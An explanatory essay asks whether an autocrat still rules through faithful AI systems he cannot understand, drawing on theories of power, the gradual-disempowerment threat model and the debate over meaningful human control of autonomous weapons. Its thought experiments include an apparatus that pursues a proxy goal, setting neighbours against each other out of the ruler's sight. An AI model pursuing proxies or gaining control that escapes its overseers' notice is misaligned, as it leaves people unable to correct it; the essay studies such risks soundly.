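# Whether an autocrat still rules through AI systems that obey him but that he cannot understand

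## The ruler, the faithful system and the missing understanding

Autocrats govern through ministers, police chiefs, generals and clerks, who carry out the ruler's orders and settle most of the details themselves. AI systems may come to do much of this work. If they do it faithfully but in ways the autocrat cannot understand, it is unclear whether he still rules. His power is real if what happens depends on what he wants, and would be different if he wanted something else. It is nominal if he holds the title and gives formal approval but what he wants does not affect outcomes.

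In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that AI-driven surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime". They also describe people handing one decision after another to AI systems until the systems have effective control. An autocrat whose state runs on AI could fit both descriptions at once.

Suppose there is unrest in one of the ruler's provinces. He gives one order, to end it without bloodshed. His apparatus, meaning the AI systems that do his policing, military, administrative and advisory work, takes several thousand measures over eleven weeks. Flour reaches some towns two days early. A detained preacher goes home on a Tuesday instead of the Friday. Bus timetables change, so two crowds that used to meet at a station no longer do. Forty young men get job offers from a port on the other coast. Hardly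 any of these measures would have done much alone, and many make sense only in light of hundreds of others. The ruler reads a one-page summary each morning, but for almost every line he could not say why the apparatus did that rather than something else. In the twelfth week the streets are quiet and nobody has died.

### What faithfulness covers

The case assumes that the AI systems are faithful to the autocrat, a property AI researchers call intent alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He gave the same definition under the name "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

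The definition is deliberately narrow. It covers what the system is trying to do, but not how much it knows or how well it does its job. In Christiano's example, a system goes to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The system is aligned because it is trying to get what the operator wants, even though it is wrong about what that is.

The definition does not require the operator to understand anything either. Suppose two rulers give the same order to the same apparatus, and one reads the file on every measure and understands its purpose, while the other reads nothing. The apparatus is aligned with both, because it is trying to do what each of them wants. Understanding matters only if the ruler wants it, in which case a faithful apparatus will try to explain. But the definition requires only that it try, and there may be no explanation that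 this ruler could understand.

Critch and Krueger (2020) offer finer terms in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which treats the relation between people and AI systems as delegation that requires three human capabilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed, for instance by shutting the system down. Critch and Krueger regard all three as integral to successful delegation, so they would hardly hold up the province as a model. But by their definitions, a person can have one capability without another. The ruler conveyed what he wanted and the apparatus acted on it, though he comprehended almost nothing of what it did.

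### Workings, reasons and options

An apparatus is opaque to the ruler when he does not understand it, and he can fail to understand it in different ways.

The autocrat may be unable to inspect the system's workings. A modern AI system computes its outputs from an enormous number of numerical weights, and reading them would not tell him why the preacher went home on Tuesday. Critch and Krueger mention debuggers and tools for visualising neural networks as current aids to inspection. But opaque workings alone are not new in government. No king could inspect his chancellor's brain, and it would be odd to conclude that no king with a chancellor ever ruled. The king could still ask for the chancellor's reasons and judge them.

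People may be unable to understand reasons even when nobody hides them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof.

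Every step of the proof is open to view, but no human has read the whole proof, as *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) points out. It quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". A version in ordinary mathematical prose would not help much, since it runs to some 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematicians may come to understand the proof, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). They can wait that long, whereas a ruler facing unrest in a province has to approve the measures now or do without them.

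The mathematicians also had an advantage over the ruler, because they knew precisely what the theorem states and had a mechanical test of whether the code proves it. The ruler can check part of his order by counting the dead and looking at the streets. But he has no comparable test of whether the unrest is over or has only gone quiet, or of what else changed in the province while his order was carried out.

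Finally, he may be unable to grasp the options the apparatus chose from. An honest adviser could spend an afternoon with an eighth-century king and still not get him to understand the choice between giving priority to stable prices and to full employment as a modern finance minister does, because the king has no concept of a price level or a labour market. In the province, the apparatus may have rejected a plan that would have restored calm in half the time because of some effect the ruler has no concept of. A ruler who cannot follow the reasons for a plan can still choose between it and another by comparing what each would bring about, but if he cannot grasp the options themselves, he can only pick at random.

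### The rest of the setting

The ruler is also assumed to be alive and of sound mind, so no regent or heir is acting in his name. His orders are clear enough to act on but leave a great deal open. The worry about such orders goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Critch and Krueger quote. In 1960, he described a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity and may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A competent and faithful apparatus would not follow an order that literally, for example by emptying the province of people to end the unrest.

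The systems also serve the ruler personally, not his party, the general staff or the firm that built them. This is probably the least realistic assumption. Critch and Krueger argue that once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, outsiders will have strong reasons to seek a share in controlling it, and its makers may quarrel over how to use it. A real autocrat would presumably spend much of his time keeping sole control of the systems. The assumption is still useful because it rules out familiar ways of losing power, such as having to share the systems with a general or being deceived by them. Any power the ruler still lacks, he then lacks because he does not understand them.

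### Kings in name only

The standard picture of nominal rule in Europe comes from Einhard's *The Life of Charlemagne*, which describes the last kings of the Merovingian dynasty, who reigned over the Franks until the mid-eighth century. The king kept his title, flowing hair and long beard. He sat on the throne, received ambassadors and gave them answers that others had suggested or even imposed on him. He owned one country estate with a very small income, and he travelled by ox-cart. The chief officer of the court, the Mayor of the Palace, ran domestic and foreign affairs. In the end Pepin, the last of these mayors, became king, and Childeric III, the last Merovingian, had his hair cut off and entered a monastery.

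Einhard wrote some seventy years after the change of dynasty, and he was not a neutral witness, because Pepin's son Charlemagne had looked after him from childhood. *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals* rejects the habit of treating him as a reliable political commentator. The chapter *Regibus solo nomine regnantibus* (2023) traces how later chroniclers adopted the story of a long Merovingian decline, and counts this as a success of propaganda by the Carolingians, Pepin's family. The historian Ian Wood finds that royal authority became insignificant only from 719, and that several kings in the decades before had been strong. Even Childebert III, who reigned from 694 to 711 and looks like a puppet of the mayor, gave court judgments of his own will against the mayor's family, according to museum-digital's *Childebert III (678-711)*. Such judgments are good evidence of real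 power, because the mayor would have wanted them to go the other way. Einhard's picture may be roughly right for the kings after 719.

Japan kept a similar arrangement for centuries. In the late twelfth century the imperial court gave the military leader Minamoto no Yoritomo the title of shogun, and he set up his own government at Kamakura. From then on, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *A global history of power*, the emperor was sovereign in name while the country was governed from elsewhere. Tokugawa Ieyasu, the founder of the last line of shoguns, had the emperor appoint him in 1603. According to the World History Encyclopedia, the imperial family had no real power by then, but its titles could still make a government legitimate. In 1615 Ieyasu issued a code for the court. Penney (2022), in *Promulgation of the Buke Shohatto and Kinchū Narabini Kuge Shohatto*, writes that the code in effect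 told the emperor to occupy himself with scholarship and the arts, and that it limited the court's political role to tasks the shogun specified.

Such a title still has some value. Wood observes that the Carolingians seem to have thought they needed a Merovingian on the throne to legitimize their own power. In Japan, the lack of the emperor's consent eventually helped bring down the shoguns. The shogunate concluded treaties with Western powers in the 1850s without his approval, and *Who is the Sovereign of Japan?* traces the turmoil that led to the Meiji revolution back to this. But others can need a monarch's consent for their own purposes without governing as he wishes.

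In his daily routine, the autocrat in the province case looks much like these monarchs. He approves papers that reach him already finished, and the apparatus may well have drafted the answers he gives to ambassadors.

The comparison fails because the men behind the throne had aims of their own. Pepin eventually took the crown himself. Ieyasu wanted his family's reign to last, so he passed the title of shogun to his son after only two years, kept the real power until he died, and restricted the court because opponents might rally round it. When such aims conflicted with the monarch's, the monarch lost, so Childeric could not have had a war that Pepin did not want. The apparatus is assumed to have no aims that compete with the ruler's, so it would have crushed the province if the autocrat had wanted that.

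A figurehead makes no decisions, and his wishes make no difference. The ruler in the province case makes no decisions either, but his wishes still affect what happens. This distinction may be less clear than it looks, because a ruler who learns about his realm only through the apparatus, much as the emperor Tiberius on Capri relied on his guard commander Sejanus, may come to want whatever its reports lead him to want.

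### He rules, or he decides nothing

On one view the autocrat plainly rules, because what he wills happens. He wanted the unrest to end without deaths, and it did. If he had given a different order, the outcome in the province would have been different. Delegation has never required understanding. A king still conquers a territory when his general wins a campaign the king could not have planned. If anything, the AI systems add to the ruler's power, since they don't steal or delay as human officials do. Anyone who denies that he rules has to say whose will prevailed instead, and there seems to be no other candidate.

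On the opposite view he does not rule, because he decides nothing. He contributed one sentence. The apparatus decided who went free, who moved to the coast and which town got flour first, and the ruler could not have made those choices or even compared the alternatives. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a whole society could drift into this position. AI systems begin with emails and administrative tasks, then go on to supervise departments and run supply chains too complex for any human to manage. People lose the skills they would need to take back command. No army can give the systems up, because a rival that kept them would outmatch it. A series of small decisions that each look sensible leads, without a coup, to what Hendrycks and colleagues call "effective control in the hands of AIs".

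Their argument is about competing economies and armies, and a single ruler facing a single province may be under less pressure. But it doesn't depend on the systems being disloyal, so it is also relevant to faithful ones. A defender of the ruler can reply that control is hardly lost when it is held by a servant who is trying only to do what his master wants.

The two sides can agree on every fact about the province and still disagree about what power is, and partly about how much of the outcome the ruler's order determined. The order required that nobody die. But a province can be quiet because bread is cheap, because its ablest organisers now live on another coast, or because neighbours have stopped trusting each other, and the order did not specify which. If the ruler would have cared which it was, and the apparatus chose as he would have chosen, the claim that he rules looks strong. If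 he has no view and could not form one, it is much harder to say whose will the choice expressed.

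## Control that is used and control that is only available

Philosophers and political theorists have proposed several tests for having power, mostly with voters, patients and politicians in mind. The tests differ over how much a powerful person has to do. The autocrat does very little, so whether he still rules depends largely on whether power he never uses counts as power.

### Power as an ability

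The political philosopher Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), treats power as an ability. People keep their abilities while they are not using them, as a pianist does when the piano is closed. Morriss calls the mistake of equating a power with its use the exercise fallacy. This mistake implies that the ruler has power over the province only during the minute when he gives his order, and not for the rest of the eleven weeks.

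According to the encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power*, the sociologist Max Weber emphasised a person's capacity to overcome resistance, whether or not he uses it, while Herbert Simon and Robert Dahl objected to drawing conclusions from a potential that might never be used. Dahl argued that power has an effect only if someone uses it. His argument has some force for a researcher who works from records, since an unused power may leave no trace in them and anybody can claim to have one. But Carl Friedrich had argued in 1937 that people may comply because they anticipate a reward or a punishment, even when nobody has demanded anything. A governor who remits a tax because he expects the king to be angry otherwise is responding to the king's power, even if the king has said nothing. Dahl's point seems better as a warning about evidence than as an account of what power is.

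Morriss also separates ability from "ableness", which is what someone can do in her actual circumstances. A pianist on a ship without a piano has the ability to play but not the ableness. The autocrat may have the ability to judge any one of the apparatus's measures, given a month to study it. He lacks the ableness to judge several thousand of them in eleven weeks, and ableness is what matters to the people of the province.

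Morriss also considers it a mistake to equate a power with the thing that gives it to someone, such as money or weapons. He calls this the vehicle fallacy. If he is right, owning the most capable apparatus any ruler has ever had does not by itself show that the autocrat is powerful. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that there is no fallacy if one measures resources relationally, since what money can do for its owner depends on how much other people have. His reply works well for the contest between the ruler and the rebels, because the apparatus far outclasses anything they own, and that is a fair measure of his power over them. But this comparison does not measure how far the apparatus's choices depend on what he wants.

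### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (1972), in *Toward a theory of social power*, offers a test for that kind of dependence. In its simplest form, a person S has power over whether an outcome E occurs if two statements are true:

- if S wanted E, E would occur;
- if S wanted E not to occur, E would not occur.

A ruler has power over an outcome if he gets what he wants and would also have got something different had he wanted that instead. Both conditions are necessary. If he wants rain tomorrow and it rains, he gets what he wants, but he has no power over the weather because it would have rained just as hard if he had wanted sun. In the province, the ruler wanted nobody to die, and nobody did. If he had wanted some of the rebels dead as a warning to the others, a faithful apparatus would have killed them, so he has power over whether people die.

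The answer may differ for another outcome, such as neighbours in the province continuing to trust each other. One has to apply the test issue by issue, and there may be no overall answer to whether the ruler has power over the province. That seems right, since ordinary rulers also control some things firmly and others not at all.

The test does not specify which circumstances to hold fixed. Dowding makes the same point about fragility. People judge ordinary objects fragile at the temperatures at which they handle them, but a scientific definition would have to state the temperature. For the ruler, the test would have to state how his wishes reach the apparatus. If he wanted the rebels dead but neither said so nor showed it, they would live. Anyone applying the test must decide whether "wanting" includes saying so, and whether it includes knowing what to say.

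The test may also be too easy to pass. A small child whose parents grant her every wish meets both conditions, although all she does is want things. This example may not refute the test, because an absolute monarch is in a rather similar position and most people would call him powerful. They probably hesitate to say the same of the child because her parents could stop granting her wishes, but whether power can depend on someone else's goodwill is a separate question.

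### The safe and the servant

Morriss uses the example of a locked safe to show that power depends on knowledge. A man who does not know the combination is physically able to make every turn that would open the safe. But if he wanted it open, it would stay shut unless he made an extremely lucky guess. Morriss concludes that the man lacks the power to open it.

When the question is what someone can bring about at will, it makes sense to count missing knowledge as missing power. People do sometimes talk as if a person who lacks only a piece of information still has the power, as when they tell a man who had a safe's combination in his pocket that he could have opened it all along. But a bank does not worry about burglars who can turn the dial but don't know the combination.

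Suppose the man has a servant who knows the combination. The man doesn't know the numbers, but he can tell the servant to open the safe, which ordinarily works just as well. The safe will be open if he wants it open and shut if he wants it shut, so he passes Goldman's test. It would be pedantic to insist that he can only have the safe opened, since we also say that kings built cathedrals.

However, the master in this example knows what he is asking for and can see whether he got it. Suppose instead that the vault holds ten thousand safes, all labelled in a language he cannot read, and he tells the servant to bring him whatever he most needs. The servant now chooses the safe as well as supplying the combination. He opens number 4,117 and brings back a document, but an equally devoted servant might have opened number 212, and the master could not tell which of them had served him better.

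The province partly resembles each case. Ending the unrest without deaths is like opening a particular safe, because the ruler knows what a death is and can count deaths. Choosing between cheap bread and jobs on another coast, with the consequences of each, is more like choosing among the ten thousand. A servant can easily make up for his master's ignorance of the means, but it is much less clear that he can make up for his master's ignorance of the options.

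### Power and luck

Getting what one wants is weak evidence of power, since some people get it without doing anything. The political theorist Brian Barry built this into his definitions, which Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, set out and discuss. Luck, for Barry, is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is the amount by which that probability rises if you try. For any one issue, then:

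probability of success if you try = luck + decisiveness

Someone's power depends on how much opposition he could overcome. The more combinations of opposing preferences his choice could prevail against, the more power he has. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but not more powerful for that reason.

Under these definitions, an autocrat becomes luckier and less decisive when the apparatus anticipates his orders, though his wishes matter as much as before. Suppose the unrest would have had a 30 per cent chance of ending without deaths if he had kept silent, and his order raised this to 90 per cent. His luck is 0.3 and his decisiveness 0.6. Now suppose the apparatus predicts his wishes so well that it would have acted without the order. The chance is then 90 per cent even if he is silent, so his luck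 is 0.9 and his decisiveness zero.

Barry could reply that power depends on a whole range of situations, and that in some of them the order would still make a difference, such as when the apparatus had misjudged what the ruler wanted. But the result then depends on whose opposition we imagine. Lukes and Haglund quote Dowding's version, which measures a person's power by the chance of getting what he wants if he acts, across all possible worlds that differ from this one only in what the other actors prefer. If the other actors are the rebels, the autocrat wins in nearly all of these worlds. If they also include the apparatus, he loses in most of them, because he can do little without its cooperation. On this definition, whether he is extremely powerful or extremely lucky depends on whether the apparatus counts as an actor or as part of his equipment.

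Dowding also argues that luck can be systematic, meaning that some groups regularly get what they want without acting, because of how society is structured. His example is capitalists, whom elected governments rarely challenge for fear of harming the economy before the next election. If capitalists are merely lucky, they will be unable to respond when someone does challenge their interests. Lukes and Haglund object that when outcomes match a group's interests year after year, chance alone is not a plausible explanation. Capitalists constrain politicians by carrying on their normal business, without intervening in politics or even thinking about it, because a government's electoral prospects depend on what they do with their money.

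The objection helps the autocrat up to a point. The apparatus gives him what he wants week after week because he wants it, so "luck" is a poor word for it. But regularity alone would not show this. If the builders had given the apparatus fixed aims that happened to suit his taste, he would be satisfied just as regularly, and his wishes would have had no part in it. Influence on the outcome is what counts in favour of both the capitalists and the autocrat.

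### The patient who cannot choose

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that such a route need not include any choice the person makes. His argument grew out of the Liberal Paradox, a theorem he published in 1970 about rules that turn individual preferences into a choice for society. It shows that no rule can handle every set of preferences, always follow a unanimous preference, and also make at least two people decisive about some matter in their own personal sphere. The theorem led to a debate about what it means to be decisive, which Pettit reconstructs in *Capability and Freedom* (2001). On the narrow reading, people are decisive if they do the choosing. Sen defended a wider reading, on which it is enough that what they would have chosen determines what happens. The first kind of liberty is called direct and the second indirect.

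In Sen's example, a patient is unconscious after an accident. The doctors know that he would refuse a certain treatment, and they withhold it although they think this lowers his chances of recovery. The patient makes no choice and does not know that there is one. Yet his preference, not theirs, determines what happens to him. Sen thinks the patient's liberty is well served, and writes that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate".

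The example is about liberty in one's own affairs, whereas the autocrat has power over other people. But in both cases an outcome can depend on someone's will in the same way. If an unconscious man can get his way through doctors who know what he wants, the autocrat does not lose his power merely because the apparatus decided when the preacher went home. This may be the best argument that he rules.

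The autocrat is worse placed than the patient in one respect, though, because he never had a view about most of what the apparatus did. The patient had a view about the treatment before the accident and presumably understood roughly what it was. One can still ask what the autocrat would have chosen, but Pettit assumes that the answer must express a disposition the person already has, and it is doubtful that the autocrat has one about options he cannot grasp.

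Pettit agrees with Sen's wider reading but adds the condition that a person's preference must be satisfied because it is his preference. Even routine satisfaction is not enough without this. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had accused Sen of counting people as free when they happened to get what they liked, and Pettit does not try to defend Sen against the charge. He does insist that a decisive preference would be decisive whatever its content. If satisfaction were enough, a man who will stay in prison whether he likes it or not could make himself free by learning to prefer prison. The autocrat meets Pettit's condition only if he would also have got a massacre, had he wanted one. This is an unpleasant requirement, but without it he might, like the prisoner, only be getting what would have happened whatever he wanted.

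### The cowboy and the alarm bells

Pettit describes several ways in which someone's preference can control what other people do. They may follow his current instructions or ones he gave long ago. They may act on their own guess about what he wants, knowing that he will dismiss them if they guess badly. Or they may aim to please somebody else with similar tastes, while he lets the arrangement stand only because it gives him what he likes. In this last case his preference has no effect until the arrangement stops working well for him, and then he reviews and changes it. Pettit calls this virtual control, as opposed to active control.

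He illustrates this kind of control with a cowboy driving a herd. The cowboy lets the cattle walk as they please and rides in only when some of them stray. If none stray, he does nothing, but it is still no accident that the herd arrives where he wants it.

Pettit argues in *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009) that the distinction between active and virtual control is independent of Sen's distinction between direct and indirect liberty. The autocrat might have active control without choosing any of the measures, if his stated wishes constantly guided the apparatus. He might also have virtual control while expressing no wishes for months, provided that he would step in if he disliked the results.

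One could object that someone who only stands by does not cause anything. Pettit (2000) takes up this worry in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, where he asks how self-interest can explain behaviour that people carry out from habit or friendship. He imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The ball never touches the posts, so they do not explain why it is rolling straight, but they do explain why its course is resilient, in that the ball would keep to more or less the same line if something pushed it. In the same way, a cowboy who never leaves his place can explain why the herd would have arrived even if a storm had frightened it.

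The comparison with posts breaks down at the point that matters most for the autocrat. A post stops a ball on contact and does not need to notice anything. A cowboy has to see that the cattle are straying. Pettit's account of self-interest includes this step. People run on habit, he suggests, until "alarm bells" make them think about what a course of action will cost them, and these alarms have to be informational. Something must tell the person that this is a situation in which his interests may suffer. He gives four examples of such signals:

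- the situation is out of the ordinary;
- the person has come to harm in such a situation before;
- others in a similar position are doing better;
- his own behaviour is drifting although his circumstances have not changed.

If the ruler cannot follow what the apparatus does, most of these warning signs are hard for him to detect. He cannot spot an unusual measure without knowing what an ordinary one looks like, and the preacher's release and the new bus timetable may puzzle him equally. Past harm can warn him only if he traced it to a kind of measure he would recognise again. He can notice drift only if he can tell a change of approach from the same approach in new conditions. He can still compare himself with other rulers, since he only needs to look at results, but their provinces may be calm or rich for reasons unrelated to how well their systems serve them.

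The autocrat will notice corpses or a crowd outside the palace, and he can then step in, so he has virtual control over such events. But he has no virtual control over a change that he would hate if he understood it but that never shows up in anything he can read. He still has the authority to step in, and the AI systems would obey, but he wouldn't know there was a reason to.

Because the apparatus is faithful, it would tell the autocrat if it detected that something had gone against his wishes, but it would usually correct the problem without being told. He most needs a warning when the apparatus is faithful but mistaken about what he wants, like the system in Christiano's example that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. In that case it may not detect anything to report. It could still tell him where it is uncertain about his wishes, but this would not reveal its confident mistakes.

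### Setting goals and reaching them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of goals rather than choices or preferences. Being in control means being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a "foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. Someone who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. A lottery winner does not control the draw either, because chance alone cannot make success reliable.

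The definition separates the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to reach them. In the province, the ruler is the entity and the apparatus is the system, although Chin and colleagues also count an AI as an entity if its behaviour is goal-directed enough. They set four requirements for control.

The entity must be able to set goals and revise them as circumstances change. This ability fails completely if the entity stops existing, and partly if it keeps choosing goals it cannot reach or gives up after one failure. The autocrat sets a goal when he gives his order. To revise it sensibly, he has to know how much progress the apparatus has made and what the effort has required, but he knows very little about the second.

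The system also needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is going on, decides what to do and intervenes, repeating this until it reaches the goal. Distorted, coarse or late information can break the loop, and so can indecision or badly timed action. Inside the apparatus the loop runs very well. A second, slower loop runs through the ruler, who reads a one-page summary each morning, considers whether to change his order, and speaks or stays silent. His information is coarse because that page has to cover several thousand measures.

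A third requirement is requisite variety, the cyberneticists' term for having enough possible responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. Strength, speed and reach all count towards it. Many small disturbances at once can overwhelm a system that could handle each alone. The apparatus has many possible responses, but the ruler can do little more than approve, refuse, stop things or give a new order.

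Finally, the goals of the system's parts must align with its higher-level goals and with each other. In the province, the part that runs the police must not undo the work of the part that delivers the flour. Alignment can fail because nobody stated a goal, because goals drift apart over time, or because the system pursues a proxy. For example, quiet streets are a proxy for the end of unrest, but a system could keep the streets quiet while the unrest continues.

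Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. This helps the autocrat's case, since he may have lost control of the bus timetable but still control whether people die. They also hold that people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems involved, which is close to what his defenders say.

The requirement that a goal not be a foregone conclusion limits how far a ruler can claim control by retreating to a vaguer goal. Chin and colleagues define a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states, and they accept that many goals are vague. If the autocrat wanted only some sort of order in the province, almost anything the apparatus did would achieve that goal. But the more outcomes a goal allows, the more likely it is that one of them would have come about anyway, and the less achieving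 it shows about who is in control.

The same requirement causes trouble if the apparatus would have calmed the province without an order. Chin and colleagues count a goal that is reliably achieved through inaction as a foregone conclusion, and the ruler could have achieved this one by doing nothing. Read strictly, this would make his order equivalent to ordering the sun to rise. It seems better to count the work of the apparatus as action, since the apparatus is the system he uses to reach his goals. It would also have responded if he had wanted a different outcome, whereas the sun would have risen regardless.

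### Four versions of the province

The tests are easiest to compare on a single issue. Suppose the autocrat would want neighbours in the province to stay on good terms after the unrest, but his order did not mention it. The streets are quiet and he gets much the same morning summary in every version below.

In the tracking version, the AI systems infer that he would want this and do it. If he had preferred his subjects to distrust each other, the systems would have arranged that instead.

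In the accident version, the apparatus still follows a standing order from the autocrat's late father to keep neighbours on good terms. The autocrat happens to want the same thing, but the apparatus would ignore any order he gave.

In the blind veto version, the apparatus aims to do what the ruler wants but wrongly treats a quiet population as his only goal. It keeps people quiet by setting neighbours against each other. He could stop this with one order, but nothing he sees gives him a reason to.

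In the figurehead version, a general has taken over the apparatus and sets neighbours against each other because it suits him. If the ruler protested, nothing would change.

| Version | Goldman: does the outcome depend on what he wants? | Barry: is he powerful or lucky? | Sen and Pettit: is his preference decisive? | Chin and colleagues: is he in control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Yes | Powerful, though lucky wherever the apparatus would have acted unasked | Yes, indirectly | Yes |
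| Accident | No | Lucky | No, only satisfied | No, he cannot re-set the goal |
| Blind veto | No, unless wanting includes knowing what to say | Powerful, if he only has to try | No, and he has no virtual control | No, he cannot sense the problem |
| Figurehead | No | Neither | No | No, the general sets the goals |

The tests mostly agree about tracking, accident and the figurehead, but they disagree about the blind veto. Barry's definitions credit the ruler with the most power here, because they depend on what would happen if he tried to change something, and he would succeed. But people try to change something only when they think it needs changing. Like the man in front of the safe, the ruler could say a sentence that would work, but he does not know which one. If the man lacks the power to open the safe, the ruler lacks power over this issue, however promptly the apparatus would obey him.

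A faithful apparatus rules out accident and the figurehead, but it is compatible with both tracking and the blind veto. The province probably contains some of each. Deaths are a matter of tracking, and the ruler would find out if the apparatus got them wrong. For less visible matters, the result depends on how well the apparatus has understood him. He can test whether he is a figurehead by ordering something trivial, such as a new bus stop, and seeing whether it is built. This test cannot reveal a blind veto, because the bus stop would be built in that case too.

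## Meaningful human control in the debate on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An army can have a soldier approve or refuse each attack, but he may have as little idea when to refuse as the ruler with a blind veto has when to stop his apparatus. People who work on arms control have worried about this for years, and campaigners, diplomats and philosophers say such a soldier lacks "meaningful human control".

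### The light and the button

Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons to centre on a definition of meaningful human control "over individual attacks". The philosopher Nathan Wood writes in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) that the group gave only a passing idea of what such control would involve.

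The phrase "meaningful human control" was meant to exclude cases like one in Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's 2015 primer on it, in which a person's task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses this case to show that a human presence is not enough. The weapon cannot fire without this person, but he doesn't know what it has detected and would press the button even if the target were a school bus. Horowitz and Scharre want operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that an attack is lawful. They also want weapons to be tested and operators to be trained.

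The ruler learns little more from his one-page summary than the man with the button learns from the light. He reads that things are going well and lets them continue. But unlike that man, the ruler gave the order that all the measures serve, so his wishes were part of the process weeks before he received the summary. Anyone who looks only at the moment of approval will miss this.

The United States uses a different formula. A Defense Department directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows the level to vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander can also exercise judgment when he decides to send the weapon out, and then not intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a paper in which Kerstin Vignard prefers "control" to "judgment",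 which she considers more passive.

The American formula looks easier for the ruler to meet, since he exercised judgment once, when he ordered an end to the unrest without bloodshed. However, the directive also lists what a weapon must offer so that people can exercise such judgment. According to the list, which Nathan Wood quotes, the weapon must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give transparent feedback on its status, and come with clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The apparatus plainly fails the first requirement, though it may well meet the last.

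### The talks in Geneva

The vagueness of "meaningful human control" was useful to diplomats. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that governments and the public can understand the idea of human control without technical knowledge, so it gave states a common language. Denmark declared that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. By November 2015, nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. But states using the phrase may still disagree about what it requires. Calvert (2025) notes in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that Horowitz and Scharre themselves criticised its continued use without an agreed meaning.

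One dispute is about the words "individual attacks". If a human has to control every attack, no weapon may operate on its own. Nathan Wood calls this a ban in disguise, and objects that it would also outlaw missile defences, which often work without a human decision. A similar standard for rulers would be just as hard to defend, since kings have always delegated.

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The treaty's expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the American term "judgment" with the campaigners' term "control". Nathan Wood suspects that some states found "meaningful human control" too political, but he regards the new phrase as its descendant. The group's 2025 draft would require the effects of an autonomous weapon to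 be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. The International Committee of the Red Cross still uses the older phrase. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, it warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

It issued this warning during the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, where states had to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. In October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed negotiations to produce a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold takes as evidence of broad support for international controls on such weapons. Early in the conference, a clear majority backed the plan for a protocol.

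Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes from a pro-treaty standpoint how the plan was dropped on the last night as the wording changed. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At around two in the morning, the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to these words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the text no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions, and states were to "elaborate" an instrument instead of negotiating one.

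The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to the legal news service Jurist, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it legally binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia had argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss hosts called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted it.

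There is still no agreed legal definition of meaningful human control by which to judge the ruler. Scholars have offered several, including a five-part one by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, but the framework that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018 has probably had the most influence among philosophers.

### A car with two sets of controls

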